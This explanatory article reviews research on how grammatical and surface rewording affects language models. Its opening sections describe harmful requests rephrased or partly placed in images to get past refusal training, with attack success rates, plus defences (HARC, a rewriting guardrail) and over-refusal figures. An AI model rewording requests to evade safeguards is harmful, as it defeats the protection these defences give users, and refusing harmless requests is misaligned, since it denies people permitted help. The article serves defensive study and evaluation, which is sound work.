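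Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, trains the model so that its internal harm and refusal signals are both active for harmful requests and both inactive for harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 43% to 9%. False refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on one benchmark and rose from 7.4% to 8.1% on another. The method needs an existing harm signal to strengthen, and it worked least well on disguised requests where that signal was nearly absent. If the harm signal survives a change of grammar, as the probe suggests, HARC should help with grammatical variation too, but Chua and colleagues didn't test this.

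Some developers have also moved away from training models simply to refuse or comply. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that focuses on whether the output is safe. Klerings and colleagues tested 16 open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to models trained this way.

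### The rewriting guardrail

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) designed a guardrail for requests that keep their meaning but arrive in an unusual format. The guardrail is a separate check around the model and needs no retraining. A language model first restates the request as a plain English instruction, without answering it. The main model then responds to the restated version. If the main model refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the system discards that response and answers the original request.

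Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail with GPT-4o on requests with parts of their text in images. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. A widely used alternative, NeMo Guardrails, let through 7% of the harmful requests but refused 42% of the harmless ones.

The researchers didn't test grammatical forms, but the approach fits the problem because models refuse harmful requests most reliably when they are phrased as plain instructions. Gemma 2 2B also refused many harmless requests in that form. If a guardrail had restated every request to that model as an imperative without changing its meaning, it would have blocked all 100 harmful requests, but also at least 25 of the 100 harmless ones, compared with 8 in the forms with the least over-refusal. That number could be higher if the restatement turned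 an innocent question about a dangerous subject into a command to do something dangerous.

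## What syntactic sensitivity means for robustness evaluation

Robustness evaluations test whether a model keeps performing well when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. A single figure from such a test usually suits only one purpose, because how much a grammatical weakness matters depends on who chooses the wording. Someone who wants harmful help can reword a request until the model complies, so a developer needs to know how often the model fails on the grammatical form it handles worst. A shop whose chatbot answers customers' questions needs to know how often customers happen to use a form the model handles badly.

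On current evidence, ordinary changes in sentence structure reduce most strong models' accuracy only slightly, and much less than typing errors do. Some constructions still cause large drops in accuracy, but broad robustness tests rarely include them.

### Three summaries of the same errors

These are invented results for a model that answers questions about sentences in five grammatical forms:

| Form | Share of users' sentences | Error rate |
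|---|---|---|
| Simple active | 84% | 4% |
| Passive | 12% | 5% |
| Full relative clause | 3.5% | 8% |
| Reduced relative | 0.4% | 19% |
| Double centre embedding | 0.1% | 32% |

The other four forms raise the error rate by 1, 4, 15 and 28 percentage points over simple active sentences, an average of 12 points. That average depends heavily on which constructions the researcher picked. Without the passive, which adds only 1 point, it would be almost 16.

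The worst case is 32%, the error rate for double centre embedding.

The expected failure rate in use weights each error rate by how often the form occurs:

0.84 × 4 + 0.12 × 5 + 0.035 × 8 + 0.004 × 19 + 0.001 × 32 ≈ 4.35%

If users wrote only simple active sentences, the failure rate would be 4%, so the harder forms add about 0.35 percentage points. Passives and full relative clauses account for roughly three quarters of that increase, because they are far more common than the other harder forms, though only slightly harder than simple actives. If the model handled double centre embedding as well as simple sentences, the failure rate would fall by only 0.03 points.

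Some researchers take the worst case for each question, counting it as failed if the model gets any version wrong. If errors in the five forms were independent, about 54% of questions would fail, more than the error rate for any single form. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 94.4% to 84.6% when it also had to answer paraphrases correctly. Part of any such fall is inevitable, because a model whose answers sometimes vary would also lose points if it had to answer the unchanged question correctly several times.

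### Noise makes the worst form look worse

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in all eight forms that an evaluator tests, with 100 questions per form. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 3 points. If the sampling errors are independent, the highest of the eight measured rates will be about 14% on average. The evaluator would report one form as weak, with an error rate about 4 points above the true rate, even though grammar had no effect. The expected highest rate rises to nearly 16% with 20 forms, and falls to about 11% with eight forms and 1,000 questions each.

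When forms do differ, only part of the gap is noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best of several noisy candidates overstates its true value, and the same reasoning applies to the worst:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured rates, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor κ is the average maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per form, and equals 1.42 for eight forms. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and noise alone would produce 3, then h² is 1 − 9/25, or 0.64. With eight forms, the worst form's measured rate would be about 2.6 points too high.

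Top leaderboard scores have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that luck inflated the leading score by 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks. They checked their correction for this inflation by choosing the leaders on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. An evaluator can similarly use half of the items to identify the worst grammatical form and the other half to estimate its error rate.

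Noise can't explain the largest score gaps between prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

### Brittlebench

Unlike a controlled syntactic test, broad prompt perturbation makes many kinds of superficial change and measures how far the scores move. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 such changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Six of the changes altered words or spacing, three padded the prompt with extra characters, three added material such as a persona, and three paraphrased the question, one of them mainly by changing its syntax.

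The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in per cent. The padding shown here is five quotation marks at each end of the text.

| Model | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Syntactic paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 77.9 |
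| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

Typing errors lowered scores by an average of 7.9 points across the eight models in the study, and syntactic paraphrases lowered them by 0.6. Two Llama models did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

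GPT-5 is the exception, with a drop of 5.7 points. But it also lost 4.8 points when the paraphrase changed mainly vocabulary and 4.6 when GPT-4o could rewrite freely, so the cause is probably a general sensitivity to rewording. The drop also varied widely between benchmarks, and GPT-5 was tested in a setting with almost no thinking.

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. They ran each model on each test once, so we cannot tell how often repeating the original test would have changed the ranking.

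Their other main result is that prompt changes account for about half of the variance in most open models' results and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. Wording can account for half of the variance even when it affects only a small share of the questions. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in every form and the other ten correctly in half of the forms, its overall accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The ten unstable questions contribute 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, which is 53% of the total. The researchers call their figure an upper bound because random variation between runs would add to it.

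### An analysis of 132,000 prompts

Another large study, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used more prompts but controlled them less tightly. It started with 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each instruction ten times, twice with each of five strategies: rewording it, surrounding it with irrelevant information, changing its style, making it vaguer, and adding typing errors. Qwen-plus answered the original and all ten rewrites, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

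Instructions with a higher average score had less variable scores, and a straight line explained 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but some of the relationship is built into the measurements. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 35, the low score reduces the average to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16. Scores near the maximum of 100 also have little room to vary.

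The scoring probably added variation of its own. Grok had to give different scores to answers that differed even subtly, and it judged every answer against the original instruction, so an answer that correctly followed a vaguer version could lose points. The study did not measure how much the scores varied when the model answered the same prompt repeatedly. It also pooled all five strategies, so its main result does not isolate the effect of syntax.

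Xie and colleagues then rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions. In coding tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77.2 to 83.2. In creative writing, the standard deviation halved, but the average fell from 78.9 to 72.6. One example turns a request to sort a list into a request for a particular sorting method. Being this specific is useful advice for writing prompts, but the lower standard deviations are weak evidence that the model became less sensitive to wording, because answers vary less when a request allows fewer of them.

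### What each approach misses

Psycholinguistics gives researchers no reason to predict that quotation marks around a prompt would lower Qwen3 8B's score by 16 points. Broad perturbation can uncover such problems because it doesn't require a hypothesis. It also shows which kinds of change deserve attention first, and typing errors clearly come before a typical change of syntax.

All the changes in Brittlebench leave the right answer the same, so they test only invariance. A model that ignored "not" could pass every one. Language models also tend to write fluent, familiar sentences when they paraphrase, so their paraphrases rarely contain a reduced relative or a doubly embedded clause. When a score does fall, the researcher often can't tell which of several differences caused the drop.

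In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) offer a way to combine the two approaches. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, 14.9% of the model's answers changed. Almost as many (14.1%) changed when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They then reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and style of language affect medical advice, comparing those changes with paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The method did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect real effects.

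For the lamb sentences, the targeted edit adds "who was" after "The girl". A harmless edit of the same size could add "all day" at the end, giving "The girl fed the lamb remained calm all day", which still has the garden path. If "all day" changes the model's answers as often as "who was" does, the model is sensitive to edits in general, and the evidence for a syntax-triggered failure is weak.

### Shallow learning or flawed tests?

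Syntactic sensitivity may mean that models have learned grammar only shallowly, as patterns tied to particular words and phrases. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many cases in which rephrasing changed a model's answer, and traces them to the training data, the design of transformers and post-training.

The most direct recent evidence comes from Wilson and Frank (2026), *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, which taught people and language models the invented verb "blorked" in active sentences only, then tested it in the passive. In the first experiment, the things that blorked were white and the things they blorked were red, a pattern that matches no English verb. People could still work out which nouns belonged where in "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", and their accuracy did not differ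 reliably between active and passive sentences. All the models did clearly worse on the passive.

In the last experiment, the sentences described people blorking drinks, so the verb could mean something like "sip". The models succeeded only when the new verb could take the meaning of a familiar one. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models' grammar remains tied to familiar words, while people can apply a purely formal rule. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, though, and nobody has shown that the result holds for the strongest models. The experiment also depended on how well each model learned a new verb from a small amount of extra training.

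The opposing view is that many reported failures come from poor tests. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 instruction templates. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when they instead had another language model judge whether the written answer was right.

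But average accuracy can stay stable while correctness on individual questions changes. Human judges checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict with all 12 templates. On the other 27%, the template changed whether the model was right, though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% got the same verdict with every template.

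Weak models also account for some of the reported sensitivity. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions. But in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three very different instructions, and could rule out differences of more than 2 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The questions themselves stayed the same, so this shows robustness to instructions but not to syntax. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) did reword its questions, which asked what a model would protect first in an emergency. Four models at their lowest thinking settings showed no reliable shift over 262 prompts.

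Larger models and models that use reasoning are not always more robust to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score recorded actions against a written instruction, and larger models tended to be more sensitive to rewording than smaller ones in the same family. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust. In *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording the instructions given to judge models reduced their consistency on all four tasks by more than random variation could explain. On two of the tasks, the evidence no longer showed an effect large enough to matter once the analysis treated models from the same company as related.

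Flawed scoring and weak models explain much of the sensitivity in benchmark averages, but not the reduced-relative results, because the target and control used the same question and scoring. Those results establish that a construction can cause errors. It is harder to determine whether shallow learning is the cause, and tests with new words, such as "blorked", are better suited to this than error rates on familiar words.

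### How a syntactic test set ages

A test set can lose its value if strong models get nearly everything right, as they already do on questions about the innermost clause of a doubly embedded sentence. If a model scores 99% on both target and control, detecting a small weakness would take thousands of pairs. The few remaining errors are also likely to be unstable. Romanou and colleagues suggest this is why wording accounted for so much of the variance on MMLU, where many models now have similar scores.

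A model may also have learned the explanation of a well-known test sentence. Papers and textbooks discuss "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" together with its correct interpretation. Evaluators can check for this with new sentences that have the same structure, such as "No software bug is too minor to be overlooked". If a model interprets the head injury sentence correctly but fails on many new ones, it has probably memorised the example.

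New thinking modes are the third cause. GPT-5 made far fewer errors on garden-path sentences at high thinking effort than at low effort, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about the other. An effect can appear to vanish between two versions of a model only because the newer one defaults to longer thinking.

Writing new test items reduces the risk that a model has memorised them. Ku's main test became public after the training cutoffs of all eight models, so none could have seen it. An evaluator who writes new items can keep some private for testing later models, and can repeat an unchanged subset to check whether old and new items show the same trend.

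Models that handled one embedded clause well still made many errors on CenterBench, whose sentences have up to six. But people rarely write such sentences and often can't follow them, so the results are better evidence of a model's limits than of its everyday reliability.

To tell whether an improvement comes from a better model or from longer thinking, the evaluator can test each version with thinking off, at the lowest setting and at the default. A "low" setting may allow more reasoning in one version than in another, so the average reasoning length is also worth recording.

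### Languages other than English

A test in another language needs its own constructions, controls and frequencies, because a translated sentence may lose the ambiguity that made it difficult. The model must also be able to handle the control. In the least-resourced languages that Chen and Jumelet tested, base models were right on fewer than 70% of simple agreement pairs, so a low score on a complex construction in those languages may reflect general weakness in the language.

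The language of the prompt can also change the result. When Chen and Jumelet put a short introduction in the test language before each sentence, the average accuracy of the largest base models rose from 81.9% to 84.0%. The gains were larger in languages with little text online.

Some apparent differences in accuracy between languages come from how the answers are phrased. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy on science questions differed by 4.4 points between English and Spanish. When the scoring allowed for several paraphrases of each answer option, the gap shrank to 1.9 points. For the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3, it shrank from 4.0 to 2.7 points. An evaluator who used only one wording per language would have mistaken part of each gap for a difference in knowledge.

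### From screening to confirmation

Evaluators can rarely afford hundreds of careful items for every construction, so it makes sense to screen many constructions cheaply and confirm a few. A workable procedure would be:

1. **Estimate frequencies.** Run a parser on a sample of real requests and count the constructions. Repeat the count from time to time, because people's prompts change.
2. **Screen widely.** Test perhaps 20 constructions with 30 item sets each, asking every version several times at the thinking setting that users have. Treat the results only as leads.
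3. **Choose what to confirm.** Take the constructions with the largest drops, along with common ones that show smaller drops, since these may cause more errors in use.
4. **Write new items.** Use different verbs and scenarios, have people check them, and add a harmless edit of matching size to each set. Fix the statistical test and the rules for excluding items before collecting any answers.
5. **Estimate the rates again.** Calculate the average effect, the worst case and the expected failure rate from the new items alone.

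A model can write many of the screening items if its instructions are strict enough. For *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), the researchers told a model to switch sentences between active and passive while preserving every number, the tense and the scope of any negation. They also told it to flag sentences that couldn't be switched instead of forcing a change.

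Ku's results show why the second round matters, because the main test alone suggested a large effect that did not exist. On its 77 questions, a small Llama model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three instructions, a statistically significant difference. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the model scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

The second round needs enough pairs to show whether a construction lowers accuracy. If a construction lowers accuracy by 5 points and 14% of pairs have one right and one wrong answer, a paired comparison would need about 430 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the evaluator is confirming five constructions and lowers the threshold to 0.01, each comparison would need about 640 pairs.

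To claim that a construction is harmless, the evaluator should choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and show that the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. Ku used this kind of equivalence test. The two smallest models showed no significant differences on the larger set, but their results were too variable to establish equivalence.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more items, wordings and repeated answers reduces the noise from each of them. It doesn't reduce the effect of having chosen one model, temperature or scoring method, so the evaluator should show how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

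Anyone who publishes such a test should therefore state:

- the exact model version, date, temperature and thinking setting
- an example of each target, control and harmless edit
- how many constructions the screening covered, including those that showed nothing
- the number of item sets and of answers per version
- error rates for target and control, with an interval for the difference
- how often the construction occurs in the intended use, and where that estimate comes from

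An invented summary might read: "On 640 new pairs, at low thinking effort, reduced relatives raised the error rate from 10% to 15% (95% interval for the increase: 2 to 8 percentage points). A harmless edit of the same size raised it by 1 point. Reduced relatives occur in 0.4% of our users' requests, so we expect them to add about 0.02 points to the overall error rate."
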